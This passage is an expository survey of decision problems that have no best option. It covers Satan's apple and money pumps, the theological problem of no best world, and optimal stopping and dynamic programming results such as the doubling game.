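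Meacham mentions theories that require this by making earlier plans or commitments rationally binding, including those of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. A familiar question for these theories is why Eve should keep to her plan when taking the next slice is better whatever else she does. Cohesive decision theory also has problems. It implies that an alcoholic should go to the bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once there. Meacham claims only that the apple counts against standard decision theory, not that it refutes it.

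### A circle that closes at infinity

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, by Bartha, Barker and Hájek, puts the apple in a wider class of cases with a discontinuity at infinity. The plan to take every slice is worth −9. Taking only slice 1 is better, taking slices 1 and 2 is better still, and so on. These later plans match the plan to take everything on more and more slices, so the sequence approaches the plan it started from. It resembles a cycle, but Eve's preferences are transitive because they follow a numerical scale, and every finite stretch of the sequence runs from worse to better.

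The theorem about continuous preferences on compact sets doesn't give Eve a maximal plan, because her preferences aren't continuous. Taking only slice 1 beats taking every slice, but it doesn't beat taking the first thousand slices, or any larger finite number, even though these plans get closer and closer to taking every slice. Her preferences do have no cycles, and her plans do form a compact set, because any infinite sequence of plans has a subsequence that eventually settles whether to take each slice.

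If dominance fails when there are infinitely many options, one natural remedy is to apply it only to choices between finitely many. This works when Eve hands in a list of slices all at once, but not when Satan offers her the slices one at a time. Each offer gives her only two options, to take the slice or refuse it, so the weaker rule still applies and leads her to take them all. To avoid this, we have to deny that she should always choose the option that is better whatever else happens, even in a choice between two.

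The trouble also arises without an imposed penalty. In "Rouble trouble", another case from Arntzenius and colleagues, the Bank of Russia gives Donald roubles 1 to 10 at noon on condition that he burns rouble 1. At 12:30 it gives him the next ten, and he burns rouble 2. The offers come faster and faster, and each adds nine roubles to his pile. By one o'clock he has accepted infinitely many offers and has nothing, because he burned every rouble at the offer with its number.

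### Money pumps against flawless preferences

The dealer could pump money out of the television viewer because her preferences formed a cycle. Eve's preferences don't form a cycle, but he can do something similar to her.

Suppose she holds a card that commits her to the slices listed on it, and it lists all of them. The dealer offers to cross off everything except slice 1 for a fee of 1, which takes her from −9 to 1/2 before the fee. He then offers to add slice 2 for 1/8, slice 3 for 1/16, and so on, charging half of each slice's value. Each trade leaves her better off. But after all of them, her card lists every slice again, and she has paid 1 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1.25.

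The viewer could avoid some money pumps by looking ahead. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tries to block this defence by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump. Looking ahead would save Eve from the dealer's first trade, since she could see that she would be paying to get the same card back. It wouldn't save her if her card began blank, because each slice would then be worth its fee whatever she did later. Even if she knew that she would buy them all, she should buy each one. She would end up at −9 and would also have paid 1/2 in fees.

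Bets can do the same to someone whose preferences are in order. In a case based on a puzzle by Vann McGee, Ivan tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers Bill Gates an endless series of bets. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first toss is tails. Bet 2 pays $9 if the first tails comes on toss 2, but costs $4 if it came on toss 1. Bet 3 pays $21 on toss 3 and costs $10 on toss 2. These three bets gain Bill an average of $1.50, 25 cents and 12.5 cents respectively, and each later bet gains half as much as the one before. The first n bets together gain him 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on average. But if he accepts them all, he is sure to lose a dollar, because whichever bet wins, the next one costs him a dollar more than the winning bet pays.

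Ivan needs payoffs that grow without limit, so an upper bound on utility would protect Bill but not Eve, whose outcomes all lie between −10 and 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases such bets are not evidence of irrationality. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude more broadly that money-pump arguments are invalid if the apple and its relatives have no other solution. That would be right if every money-pump argument relied on the principle that an agent who loses through a series of individually attractive trades must have irrational preferences, because Eve would be a counterexample to that principle.

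But a defender of ordinary money pumps can limit the principle to finite series. The viewer has lost three cents after three trades, whereas Eve is more than 8 better off after any finite number of trades with the full card and loses only once infinitely many trades are complete. The limit isn't arbitrary, because finitely many real improvements do add up to an improvement. The limit weakens the wider conclusion considerably, though it leaves open whether even a finite pump proves anything about rationality.

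### Predicting one's own choices

Eve's decision may also depend on what she expects to do, and thinking about the decision may change what she expects. Bartha, Barker and Hájek study this with a theory of *deliberative dynamics*, in which an agent keeps revising her predictions about herself until they stop changing. They often simplify the problem so that Eve loses the Garden only if she takes every slice, and Satan stops offering slices once she refuses one. A slice is then worth taking only if she will refuse a later one, much as waiting to drink the wine was worthwhile only if the owner eventually drank it.

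For each slice, Eve begins with a probability that she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. From these probabilities she calculates how likely she is to take every slice. If taking a slice now looks better than refusing it, she raises the probability that she will take it, and if it looks worse, she lowers it. Then she recalculates from the new probabilities.

Suppose she is 99 per cent sure at each slice that she would take it. Her chance of taking the next hundred is about 37 per cent, the next thousand about 0.004 per cent, and all the rest zero. Every slice therefore looks safe, and her probability of taking each one goes up. Now suppose it has gone up so far that her chance of refusing slice n is only 1/2ⁿ. Her chance of ever refusing a slice after slice 10 is then less than one in a thousand. Taking slice 10 would almost certainly lead to expulsion, so she should refuse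 it, and her probability of taking it goes down.

Whether she is pushed toward taking or refusing a slice depends on whether her chances of refusing add up to a finite number. If they don't, she is sure to refuse eventually, and each slice is worth taking. If they do, then beyond some point she is nearly sure never to refuse, and taking the slices there looks disastrous. Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that her predictions are stable only if her probability of taking each slice is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

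Some of these resting places keep her in the Garden. Suppose she is certain that she would take the first hundred slices and refuse slice 101, but that if she took 101 she would take every slice after it. Refusing 101 is then the right choice, since taking it would mean expulsion. But her prediction that she will refuse it is stable only because she has no doubt at all about choices she never expects to face, and the rule for revising probabilities can't change a probability of exactly 0. If she comes to think there is even a slight chance that she would refuse slice 150, the same process makes that refusal increasingly likely, and once she is sure enough of it, slice 101 is safe to take.

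The process helps her even less in the original version, where she can refuse one slice and take the next. If she can't influence her later choices, taking slice n is better by 1/2ⁿ whatever she predicts. Unless she began with a probability of 0 for taking some slices, deliberation only makes her more confident that she will take them all.

### Bales's defence of causal decision theory

Bales's *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* defends causal decision theory against the charge that it is a bad theory because its followers foreseeably do badly. He thinks the apple is a clearer threat to causal than to evidential decision theory. On a natural reading, taking one slice is strong evidence that Eve will take others, and an evidential theorist would count that against taking it.

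A charge of this kind requires a foreseeable, avoidable and uncompensated loss, and a reason to call the whole series of choices irrational. For Bales, the reason is that the agent could have followed another series that she prefers. But whichever slices Eve takes, there is another series that she prefers, so by this standard every series is irrational. She faces a rational dilemma about whole series of choices, and causal decision theory can't be at fault for leading her to an irrational series if every series is irrational. A critic might reply that we shouldn't assess whole series for rationality, but then the charge against the theory fails too.

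This defeats the charge as Bales states it. Expulsion is still not a reasonable result, because Eve's options are not all equally bad. If she stops after seven slices, she could have done better by at most 1/128, but if she takes them all, she does worse by 9 than if she had refused everything. A critic can therefore use a weaker standard, that a good theory shouldn't foreseeably leave its followers far short of the least upper bound when other plans would bring them close to it. Eve can meet this standard, so it creates no dilemma, and causal decision theory without binding or influence fails it.

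Bales considers a standard that depends only on whether the agent ends up worse off than she began, and finds no good reason to give her starting point special importance. His objection doesn't apply to the more modest standard, which doesn't use her starting point.

Bales can also limit the scope of causal decision theory. He thinks cases with no best option show that the theory can't apply correctly to every situation, and he would restrict it instead of rejecting it. A complete theory would then agree with it in finite cases and handle infinite ones in some other way. Arntzenius and colleagues call such a restriction a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort, because it looks designed to avoid the puzzles. Bales denies that his restriction is ad hoc, but he still needs to explain what Eve should do, because the restricted theory doesn't cover her case.

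In finite cases the restricted theory needs no such help. Suppose Satan cuts only a million slices and God expels Eve for taking a thousand or more. Taking a slice no longer dominates refusing it, because she loses 10 by taking the thousandth. She can foresee that she will refuse that one, so under causal decision theory she should take the first 999, which are the largest, and leave the rest. She does this without binding herself, and no other plan would give her more.

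## Creating a world when every world could be better

Some of Eve's trouble comes from her own limits, since she would be safe if she could bind herself. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a chooser who has no limits. Traditional Jews, Christians and Muslims hold that God is a perfect being who created everything else. Philosophers usually picture him surveying the *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be, and making one of them actual. Such a chooser already knows every option, loses nothing by choosing a better one and can keep any resolution. If he settles for less than he could have had, he can't excuse it by the time or effort of looking further.

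Leibniz thought that there was a best possible world and that God chose it, which is hard to believe of a world with so much suffering. Many philosophers, following Thomas Aquinas, answer that no world is best. Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, quotes Richard Swinburne's reason. If the inhabitants of a world enjoy living there, adding a few more happy inhabitants, far enough away to disturb nobody, makes a better world, which can be improved in the same way. Worlds would then form an endless improving sequence, like the numbers of good days.

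The idea that every world could be better seems to help believers, because nobody can blame God for failing to make the best world if there isn't one. But critics of religion have turned it into an argument that a perfect God is impossible.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Kraay (2010), in *The Problem of No Best World*, sets out the difficulty as four claims:

- For every world that God could make actual, there is a better one that he could make actual instead.
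- If the product of someone's making a world actual could have been better, then, other things being equal, the action could have been morally or rationally better.
- If the action could have been better, then, other things being equal, the one who performed it could have been better.
- There could be a being whom nothing could possibly surpass in power, knowledge, goodness or rationality.

Suppose such a being creates a world. By the first claim, a better world was available, so the action could have been better, and therefore the creator could have been better. But nothing could be better than an unsurpassable being. Anyone who accepts the first three claims must therefore conclude that a perfect God is impossible. The argument would work just as well if every possible world were free of evil.

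The philosopher William Rowe argued that if a being creates one world when it could have created a better one, then there could be a morally better being. The creator might still be very good, but it "could not be an absolutely perfect moral being". According to Leftow, Rowe supports this by arguing that a creator picks only a world it judges acceptable, and that what it judges acceptable indicates how good it is.

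Leftow replies that "perfect" may mean either that nobody in the same world is morally better than God or that nobody in any possible world is. He accepts that God is perfect in the first sense but doubts the second, because he thinks a God who is perfect in every world might still be morally better in one world than in another. This blocks the argument, but Kraay notes that most traditional believers would refuse to give up the idea that God is unsurpassable in the stronger sense.

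William Hasker argues instead that God is not at fault. Since no world is best, God cannot do his best, and nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. Hasker thinks this also excuses God for not doing better than he did. Kraay replies that the two failures differ. Making the best world is not a task at all if there is no such world, but whichever world God makes, he could have made a better one.

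### Choosing at random above a threshold

In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) defend a proposal they first made in 1994. They imagine an all-powerful, all-knowing and good creator called Jove. He first discards the unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some people's lives are not worth living. He numbers the rest 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the worst, and picks one at random. World 777 comes up, and he creates it. The Howard-Snyders think that nobody could have acted better than Jove, even though he could have created a better world.

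They test this by comparing Jove with rivals. Juno also picks at random and gets world 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but neither of them controlled the result, so she is no better than he is. Thor deliberately chooses world 888. If that makes him better than Jove, it also makes him better than Juno, who is Jove's equal. But Juno's world is better than Thor's, so the quality of Thor's world can't be what makes him better. Nor can he be better because he refuses any world that a better one beats, since anyone who followed that rule would never create a world.

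Rowe replied that Thor has a higher standard, since he would settle for world 888 but not for world 777. The Howard-Snyders ask what reason Thor could have for drawing the line at 888. Fondness for the number would not make him better than Jove, and if he rejects 887 because 888 is better, he has the same reason to reject 888 in favour of 889. A suitable reason would be a general principle, such as "no world in which anyone suffers pointlessly is acceptable". If there are only finitely many such principles, Jove can use the strictest, and Thor can't have a higher standard. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to think there are infinitely many.

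Kraay argues that a principle can concern an amount, such as "no world with fewer than a million happy inhabitants is acceptable", and that we can raise the million without end. People who accept Swinburne's reason for thinking that no world is best can hardly object that the number of inhabitants doesn't matter. The Howard-Snyders could reply that a million is as arbitrary as 888, but they would then have to explain why the line should not be higher. A ban on pointless suffering avoids that difficulty because it marks a difference in kind between worlds, which makes a threshold easier to justify for worlds than for days. Kraay calls his case suggestive rather than decisive.

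In his second objection, he allows Jove the strictest possible principle. Odin sorts the worlds as Jove does and takes Jove's random result, but adds one to it, so when Jove gets 777, Odin creates 778. Juno did better than Jove only by luck, but Odin does better every time because of how he chooses. The Howard-Snyders excused Jove because he didn't control the random result, but he could have chosen to add one to it. Someone who added two would beat Odin, so there is always a better method of choosing, just as there is always a better world.

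### Why the lottery cannot be fair

A random choice among infinitely many acceptable worlds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, cannot give each world an equal chance, as impartiality seems to require, if probabilities add up in the standard way. If each world had a chance of one in a million, the first two million worlds would have a total chance of 2, and no total can exceed 1. Any smaller chance above zero would also give a total above 1 once enough worlds were counted. If each world had a chance of zero, the total would be zero, but it must be 1 because Jove is certain to get one of them.

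A device could pick a point fairly between 0 and 1, because a fair pick there gives intervals of equal length equal chances. A numbered list of worlds has no such intervals, so a pick from it can't be fair in this sense.

Jove can still use a lottery with unequal chances. But as in Wald's game, for any such lottery there is some number that the result will almost certainly not exceed, and he could be certain of exceeding that number by adding it to every result. He largely decides how good a world he will make when he designs the lottery, so he leaves very little of the choice to chance.

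Milchtaich's weaker rule for probabilities does permit a lottery in which every world has the same zero chance. But when 777 came up, Jove could be certain that a second draw would give him a better world, and he would then have the same reason to make a third. Kraay (2008), in *Can God Choose a World at Random?*, raises a milder form of this worry by asking why God should use the first result rather than the second. He doubts that this objection is decisive, but with this lottery God would have a positive reason to draw again.

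Kraay's main argument concerns the device God would use to choose a world at random. God could presumably use many different devices. If several are equally good and none is better, he has no reason to use any particular one, and picking one at random would require a further device. If the devices get better without end, as Odin's trick suggests, he faces the original problem again. Kraay concludes that God can defensibly choose at random only if exactly one device is available, which Kraay finds extremely implausible.

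The regress would not worry a human, who can simply take one of two equally good coins from her pocket. Jonathan Strand suggested to Kraay that God might likewise "just pick" a world without any device. Kraay doubts that a being who did so would be unsurpassable. The endless supply of better methods is therefore a greater difficulty for God than the regress, because it matters which of those methods he uses.

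### Satisficing by a chooser who knows everything

Langtry thinks that God may knowingly create any good enough world without using a lottery, for the same reason that you may name a good enough number of days.

Langtry begins with an ambiguity in Rowe's argument. To "do something less good than one could" may mean performing a worse action or performing an action with worse results. A God who creates the lesser of two worlds brings about a worse result, but he performs a worse action only if better results always make an action better, which people who think that some duties matter independently of results deny. Langtry grants, however, that the better result makes the better action when other things are equal, so he still needs his exception for choices with no best option.

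His account of a good enough world starts from what makes worlds valuable. Suppose the best worlds are those with many large communities in which people enjoy justice, a rich culture and fellowship. A world is then good enough if it is not disappointing by those values and is abundantly better than the worlds that are barely not disappointing. As with his advice to multiply the number of days by a thousand, the values explain where disappointment ends but not how much better a world must be to count as abundantly better.

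Langtry adds that denying God's existence would not remove the problem. The guardian who names a child's good days faces it too, and any adequate moral theory must include some guidance for her. That is true, but Rowe could reply that the guardian doesn't have to be perfect, so it is not a serious problem for her if another guardian could have done better.

Kraay turns this difference into a general objection to borrowing defences of satisficing from human life. Simon's defence rests on the limits of our knowledge and powers of calculation, and God has no such limits. Slote appeals to moderation, but a God who makes a far worse world than he could have, without sparing himself anything, is hardly being moderate. Others say that an option can be worse from one legitimate point of view and better from another, but everyone in this debate assumes that the better world is objectively better.

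Kraay argues that even a successful defence might not be enough, because it would show only that God is permitted to satisfice. As Slote himself holds, two people can both act permissibly although one acts better than the other. So if God did only what was permitted, a better being might still be possible.

This last point counts against Slote's kind of defence more than against Langtry's. Langtry denies that a creator who makes a better world must act better, so he leaves no room for a superior creator. The weak spot in his argument is his assumption, in the case of the days, that a wise choice must be possible. For God, he would need to assume that a perfect choice is possible, which Rowe denies.

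A more recent defence faces the same difficulty. Chris Tucker proposed in 2016 that God aims to make the world as good as he can, not merely good enough, but accepts less because of a competing consideration, as someone might give up part of her own welfare for her family. For God, the competing consideration is that there is no best world. Tucker compares this to a genie offering you any degree of welfare you like, where it seems reasonable to name a high one and stop there. Kraay (2021) responds to Tucker in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*

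Kraay objects that an all-knowing being would not aim at a maximum it knows doesn't exist. He also thinks that the absence of a best world, unlike concern for one's family, is not independent of the good it is supposed to compete with. Most importantly, Tucker counts something as a competing consideration only if it justifies taking less, so by calling the absence of a best world such a consideration, he assumes that a perfect being can take less. Moreover, the absence of a best world explains at most why God doesn't create the best, and gives him no reason to create world 777 rather than 778.

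### How Rubio reaches the conclusion that no world is possible

Rowe's argument leaves the world standing and removes God. Rubio starts from God and a few rules of choice and derives that there could be no world at all. His rules are weaker than the principle that one must never choose a dominated option:

- Any option worse than an impermissible one is also impermissible.
- The worst option is impermissible, unless it is the only one.
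- A permissible option stays permissible when others are removed (the removal premise).

None of them on its own rules out every option on an endless list. Rubio combines them with the claim that God exists in every possible world, is perfectly good and rational in all of them, and chooses which world is actual. If so, a world that it would be wrong or irrational for God to create could not exist. Many believers already reason this way when they conclude that all suffering must have a point because God would never allow pointless suffering.

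We can number the worlds by how good they are, with 0 as the world that contains only God. Suppose the numbers run without end in both directions, so there is no best or worst world. Most believers think that God may not create certain worlds. Suppose that −5 is one of them.

1. Worlds −6, −7 and so on are worse than an impermissible world, so they are impermissible too.
2. God could not create any of these worlds, so they are impossible and are not among his options.
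3. World −4 is now the worst option, so it is impermissible, and therefore impossible.
4. World −3 is now the worst option, and it goes the same way.

The process continues through 0, 1, 2 and every higher number, because removing the worst world always makes another world the worst. This rules out every world, although one obviously exists. Starting from any forbidden world other than −5 would give the same result.

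The argument also works if God leaves some things to chance or to people's free choices, and chooses only how the world starts and how he will respond to whatever happens. Rubio ranks these plans instead of worlds and eliminates them in the same way.

His shorter argument is close to the two-premise argument about the days. Both use the removal premise, but his compares each world with all the better ones at once, so the rule against choosing the worst option excludes it.

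### Rubio's way out and the ones he rejects

One response is to give up the claim that God exists necessarily, as Swinburne does. If some possible worlds lack God, a world that God is not permitted to create might still be possible. Rubio answers that the paradox returns if we rank descriptions that specify everything about a world except whether God exists. As long as God must be good and rational wherever he exists, he could not create a world that fits a forbidden description, and the elimination proceeds as before.

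Satisficers will deny that the worst option is always impermissible, since the worst of several options might be excellent. Rubio defends the rule by saying that the worst option has the least in its favor considered on its own and, unlike every other option, isn't better than any alternative. This shows that the case for the worst option is the weakest, but it may still be strong enough to make choosing it permissible, as when someone orders the least good of five superb meals.

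He also argues against a fixed threshold. Suppose you consider $77 good enough, and a man with exactly $77 in his account gives you a blank cheque. His bank keeps accounts to any fraction of a cent and cancels any cheque that would empty one. You can write any amount below $77, but none is good enough and none is best, so your standard doesn't help you choose.

A fixed threshold on its own fails in that case, but a near-optimal rule works because $76.99 is within a cent of the least upper bound. Rubio dismisses standards that depend on the available options, partly because he thinks they conflict with the removal premise, but the near-optimal rule is consistent with it. However, the rule requires values with an upper bound, and Rubio assumes only that the worlds can be ranked. If worlds improve without limit, God can't use the rule to choose one.

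Rubio argues that a threshold for whole worlds would also excuse terrible acts. If there were infinitely many other universes full of happy people, you could kill everyone around you and perhaps still leave the whole above the threshold. Langtry escapes this objection because he allows satisficing only where there is no best option, and the killer can do better by killing nobody.

Rubio's own solution comes from the theologian Marilyn McCord Adams. She held that God is so much greater than his creatures that he has no place in the network of rights and duties that binds them. On this view, God could create any world, however bad. He may still act for reasons, because a reason does not always compel the one who acts on it.

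Rubio presents this as a denial of the supposition that some world is forbidden. That blocks the long argument, which starts from a forbidden world such as −5. The shorter argument doesn't need that supposition, so to avoid its conclusion he must exempt God from the rules of choice themselves. He accepts that no moral or rational norms govern the choice, but this has a serious drawback, because believers could no longer say that God's goodness excludes a world of unrelieved torment.

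The exemption may not answer Rowe either. Robert Adams had argued that God could create less than the best without wronging anyone. Rowe replied, in a passage Kraay quotes, that God's perfect goodness might make creating the best world necessary even if he had no duty to create it. By the same reasoning, a God with no duties could still be less good than a creator who made something better.

Others reject the premise that there is no best world. Kraay has proposed that the best world is a multiverse containing every universe worth creating, and Nevin Climenhaga has used an argument about infinite value to defend the claim that there is a best world. Rubio (2019) argues against both in *In Defense of No Best World*, using assumptions about set theory to resist the multiverse. Timothy O'Connor's version of a multiverse shows how set theory might matter. According to Kraay, O'Connor thinks that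 no collection of good universes is best because, for any infinite number of them, there is a larger infinite number.

Rubio's rules permit choosing an option when it is the only one, so God could create a world if only one were possible. But then nothing could have been different from how it is. Kraay reports the same worry about the view that God had to create a unique best world, and also asks whether such a God would be free or deserve thanks.

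### What carries over to other choosers

The elimination of worlds one after another works only for God. If you are offered as many good days as you name, refusing is the worst option, and Rubio's rules forbid it. But you can still refuse, however foolish that would be, so naming one day doesn't become the worst option and the elimination stops after one step.

The shorter argument applies to anyone, because it relies only on the rules of choice. Kraay lists Rubio and Sorensen as defenders of the view that humans have no permissible choice in such cases. Odin's trick also works for anyone who picks a number of days by lottery, since she could add a day to the result.

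Rowe's argument is a problem only for a being who is supposed to be perfect. You can choose sensibly even if you could have chosen better, and even if someone wiser perhaps would have. An upper limit on value would also help you, but it would not help God, because however close his world came to the limit, he could still have made a better one.

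## A doubling game with no best time to stop

An upper limit on value helps a chooser who will settle for getting close to it. Average winnings can have such a limit even when the prizes have none. Suppose you toss a fair coin as many times as you like. After n heads in a row, you may stop and take 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1) dollars. The first tail ends the game and leaves you with nothing. You can take $1 after one head, about $2.67 after two, $6 after three and about $931 after ten. Assume for now that you care only about your average winnings.

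However many heads you have, tossing once more and then stopping pays more on average than stopping now. With three heads, you can take $6 or toss for an even chance of $12.80 or nothing, which averages $6.40. With n heads, stopping now gives you 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1). Tossing once more and then stopping gives you, on average, half of 2ⁿ⁺¹ × (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2ⁿ × (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is always larger, because (n + 1)/(n + 2) is larger than n/(n + 1).

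At the start of the game, the chance of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the plan "stop after n heads" has an expected value of 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

| Plan | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after 1 head | 1/2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Stop after 3 heads | 1/8 | $6 | $0.75 |
| Stop after 9 heads | 1/512 | $460.80 | $0.90 |
| Stop after 99 heads | 1 in 6.3 × 10²⁹ | $6.3 × 10²⁹ | $0.99 |
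| Never stop | 0 | none | $0 |

No rule reaches an average of $1. While you are still playing, you know only how many heads you have thrown, so you can only stop after a fixed number of heads, pick that number by lottery, or never stop. A lottery over plans that each average less than $1 also averages less than $1. If you never stop, you will eventually throw a tail with probability 1 and win nothing. The least upper bound on the average is therefore $1, and stopping after 99 heads comes within a cent of it.

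Like the wine, the game has a discontinuity at infinity, because never stopping pays nothing. But the owner of the wine ends up with nothing only by waiting forever, while someone who always tosses once more loses everything after two tosses on average.

Few people would want to stop after 99 heads, since they would almost certainly win nothing. One reason is that most people have a limited use for money. Suppose you need $1,000 and have no use for more. Stopping after ten heads is then worth about $0.91, but stopping after eleven is worth only $0.49, because your chance of winning has halved and you have no use for the extra money. Ten heads is therefore the best place to stop. Any limit on how much a prize can be worth to you also creates a best place to stop, since each toss halves your chance of winning and the prizes can't keep growing in value to make up for it. Such a limit didn't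 help the owner of the wine, who risked nothing by waiting. From here on, we assume that each dollar matters as much as the last.

### The game as a decision process

In a decision process, an agent moves between states over time, and her actions determine her rewards and the chances of the next state. In the doubling game, the state is either the number of heads so far or "game over", and the actions are to stop or to toss. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, such as "toss with fewer than 99 heads, and stop with 99 or more". This policy is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

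The value of a state is the least upper bound on the average payoff that policies can earn from it. In *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2019) call a policy ε-optimal if it comes within a chosen tolerance ε of the value.

The value of having n heads is 2ⁿ. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) describes a test from the mathematician David Blackwell that shows you can't do better. The test assigns each state a number that is zero or more. If, for every action, the immediate reward plus the average number of the next state is at most the current state's number, then no policy can earn more from any state than that state's number. Here the state with n heads gets 2ⁿ and "game over" gets 0. Stopping pays less than 2ⁿ, and tossing leads with equal chance to a state numbered 2ⁿ⁺¹ or to "game over", which averages exactly 2ⁿ. So 2ⁿ is an upper bound, and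 you can get as close to it as you like by planning to stop later.

We can see why no policy is optimal by using two conditions that Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, adapts from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. Their book *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) treats a gambler's fortune as the state and the bets open to him as the actions. A policy is *conserving* if, for every action it takes, the reward plus the average value of the next state equals the value of the current state. It is *equalizing* if the average value of the state it leads to shrinks to zero over time. Hordijk showed that when total rewards are finite, a policy is optimal exactly when it meets both conditions.

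In the doubling game, only tossing conserves value, since stopping with n heads gives up a share 1/(n + 1) of it. But always tossing isn't equalizing. After N tosses, you have a 1/2ᴺ chance of being in a state worth 2ᴺ, so the expected value of your state is still 1 however large N is, yet you never collect any money.

### Two ways for a stopping problem to go wrong

Statisticians call the study of such games optimal stopping. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations, a reward for stopping after each one, and a reward for never stopping. It assumes that some quantity with a finite average is at least as large as every reward. The doubling game breaks this assumption. If someone with perfect foresight warned you just before the first tail, you would stop with the largest prize on offer in that game. Your average winnings would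 be infinite, because a run of one head would add $1/4 to the average, a run of two $1/3, a run of three $3/8, and so on, with the amounts approaching $1/2.

The wine meets this condition, since no bottle is worth more than 1 on the scale where its value approaches 1, yet there is no best day to drink it. We also need never stopping to be worth at least as much as the limit the rewards approach. If both conditions hold, a best rule exists. The doubling game meets the second condition, because after a tail every reward is zero and never stopping also pays zero. The wine does not meet it, because the rewards approach 1 and never drinking is worth 0.

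A problem that Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins studied in 1965 meets both conditions. You toss a coin repeatedly and, when you stop, receive the proportion of heads so far. That proportion can't exceed 1, and if you never stop, it approaches 1/2, which is the amount you receive in that case. If the first toss is heads, you should stop, since you can't do better than 1. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* reports that Chow and Robbins found a rule that averages more than 0.79.

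### When some policy is best

Hordijk proves that an optimal stationary policy exists if there are finitely many states, each state has finitely many actions, and total rewards are finite under every policy. The doubling game has only two actions but infinitely many states.

Having finitely many states doesn't guarantee that a best choice exists. In an example of Hordijk's, a player on each round sets her chance a of winning a prize of 1 and her chance b of winning a prize of 2, where b can't be more than the square root of a. If she wins neither, she plays another round. With a at 0.01 and b at 0.1, she wins 1.91 on average and waits about nine rounds. With a at 0.0001 and b at 0.01, she wins 1.99 on average and waits about 99 rounds. Lowering a further while keeping b at its limit brings her average closer to 2, but if she sets a at zero, b must also be zero and she never wins anything.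 There are only three states and no prize is larger than 2, but she has infinitely many settings to choose from and none is best.

Decision processes are safer when rewards can only be costs, because a player who puts off a cost forever loses nothing, unlike one who puts off a prize. Ralph Strauch studied these processes in 1966, a year before Blackwell's paper on rewards that are never negative. No state is worth more than 0. Suppose the starting state is worth −10. Under a conserving policy, the rewards so far plus the value of the current state always average −10. Since the current state is worth 0 or less, the costs so far can't average more than 10. A conserving policy is therefore optimal even if it isn't equalizing. If each state has finitely many actions, at least one of them conserves value, so an optimal policy exists even with infinitely many states.

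Blackwell proved in 1970 that if a process with non-negative rewards has an optimal policy, it has a stationary one. Orkin's *On Stationary Policies* (1974) extended this from states that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on to more general collections of states, though the stationary policy may fail on a set of starting states with probability zero. Hordijk proved a version that allows both positive and negative rewards.

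### How simple a near-optimal policy can be

When no policy is optimal, near-optimal ones may have to be more complicated. Blackwell's 1967 example, as Peerzada presents it, is a simpler doubling game in which you can take 2ⁿ − 1 dollars after n heads. The value of having n heads is again 2ⁿ. At the start of a game, a plan to stop after n heads is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the same as n good days on our first scale.

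No stationary policy comes within half a dollar of the value from every state. If the policy stops at some number of heads, a player who starts there gets exactly a dollar less than the value. If it never stops, every player gets nothing. A policy that also depends on where you started can do better. If you always stop seven heads after your starting point, you fall short of the value by only 1/128 of a dollar, wherever you started. Under this policy, a player who starts with three heads stops at ten, while one who starts with ten continues to seventeen, so a player with ten heads has to remember the starting point to know whether to stop.

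Measuring the shortfall as a share of the value removes the difficulty. If you stop whenever you have seven heads or more, you get at least 127/128 of the value from every state, because the missing dollar is a smaller share of a larger prize. Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved that when rewards are non-negative, values are finite and we can number the states, some stationary policy earns at least any given share below 100 per cent from every state. In our first game, "stop with 99 heads or more" earns at least 99 per cent. Whether to measure the shortfall in dollars or as a share depends on the chooser. A dollar is a small loss for someone who has 2⁹⁹ of them, unless, as we assumed, each dollar matters as much as the last.

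Ornstein also showed that the result can fail when there are uncountably many states, such as the points on a line. In his example, you can reach a goal from any state with a probability as close to 1 as you like, but every stationary policy has some starting state from which the probability is less than 1/2. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, recovered most of the result. If the starting state is drawn from a known probability distribution, then for any share below 100 per cent, some stationary policy earns at least that share of the best possible value, except from a set of starting states that has probability 0 of being drawn.

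### Remembering how long one has been going

Some aims require more than reaching a goal once. Suppose a courier must keep returning to the same village forever, and on each trip he can use any of infinitely many bridges. Bridge 1 has a 1/2 chance of collapsing, bridge 2 a 1/4 chance, bridge 3 a 1/8 chance, and so on. Each bridge is safer than the one before, so he has no best bridge and no best policy. If he always uses the same one, it is certain to collapse eventually. If he uses bridge 8 on the first trip, bridge 9 on the second and so on, his total risk is at most 1/256 + 1/512 + ... = 1/128.

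This is a version of an example in the 2019 paper by Kiefer, Mayr, Shirmohammadi and Totzke. The courier's near-optimal policy requires him to count his trips, and no fixed amount of memory is enough. If he can remember only a fixed number of things, every trip carries at least some minimum risk, and running that risk forever is fatal. Eve's slips worked the same way, since she was safe only if their chances added up to a finite total. By contrast, someone who needs to reach a goal only once can come as close as she likes to the best possible chance of success without remembering anything.

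In 1979 the mathematician Theodore Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough when the aim is to visit a goal infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues showed that it isn't. In their counterexample, a player passes through stages, each longer than the last. In each stage she can try to reach a goal, but trying risks losing for good. If she looks only at her current state and the number of steps so far, she is certain to fail, either because she takes too many risks or because she reaches too few goals. If she also remembers whether she has reached a goal in the current stage, she can succeed with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. Until she has reached one, she accepts the risk, and afterwards she takes the safe route through the rest of the stage.

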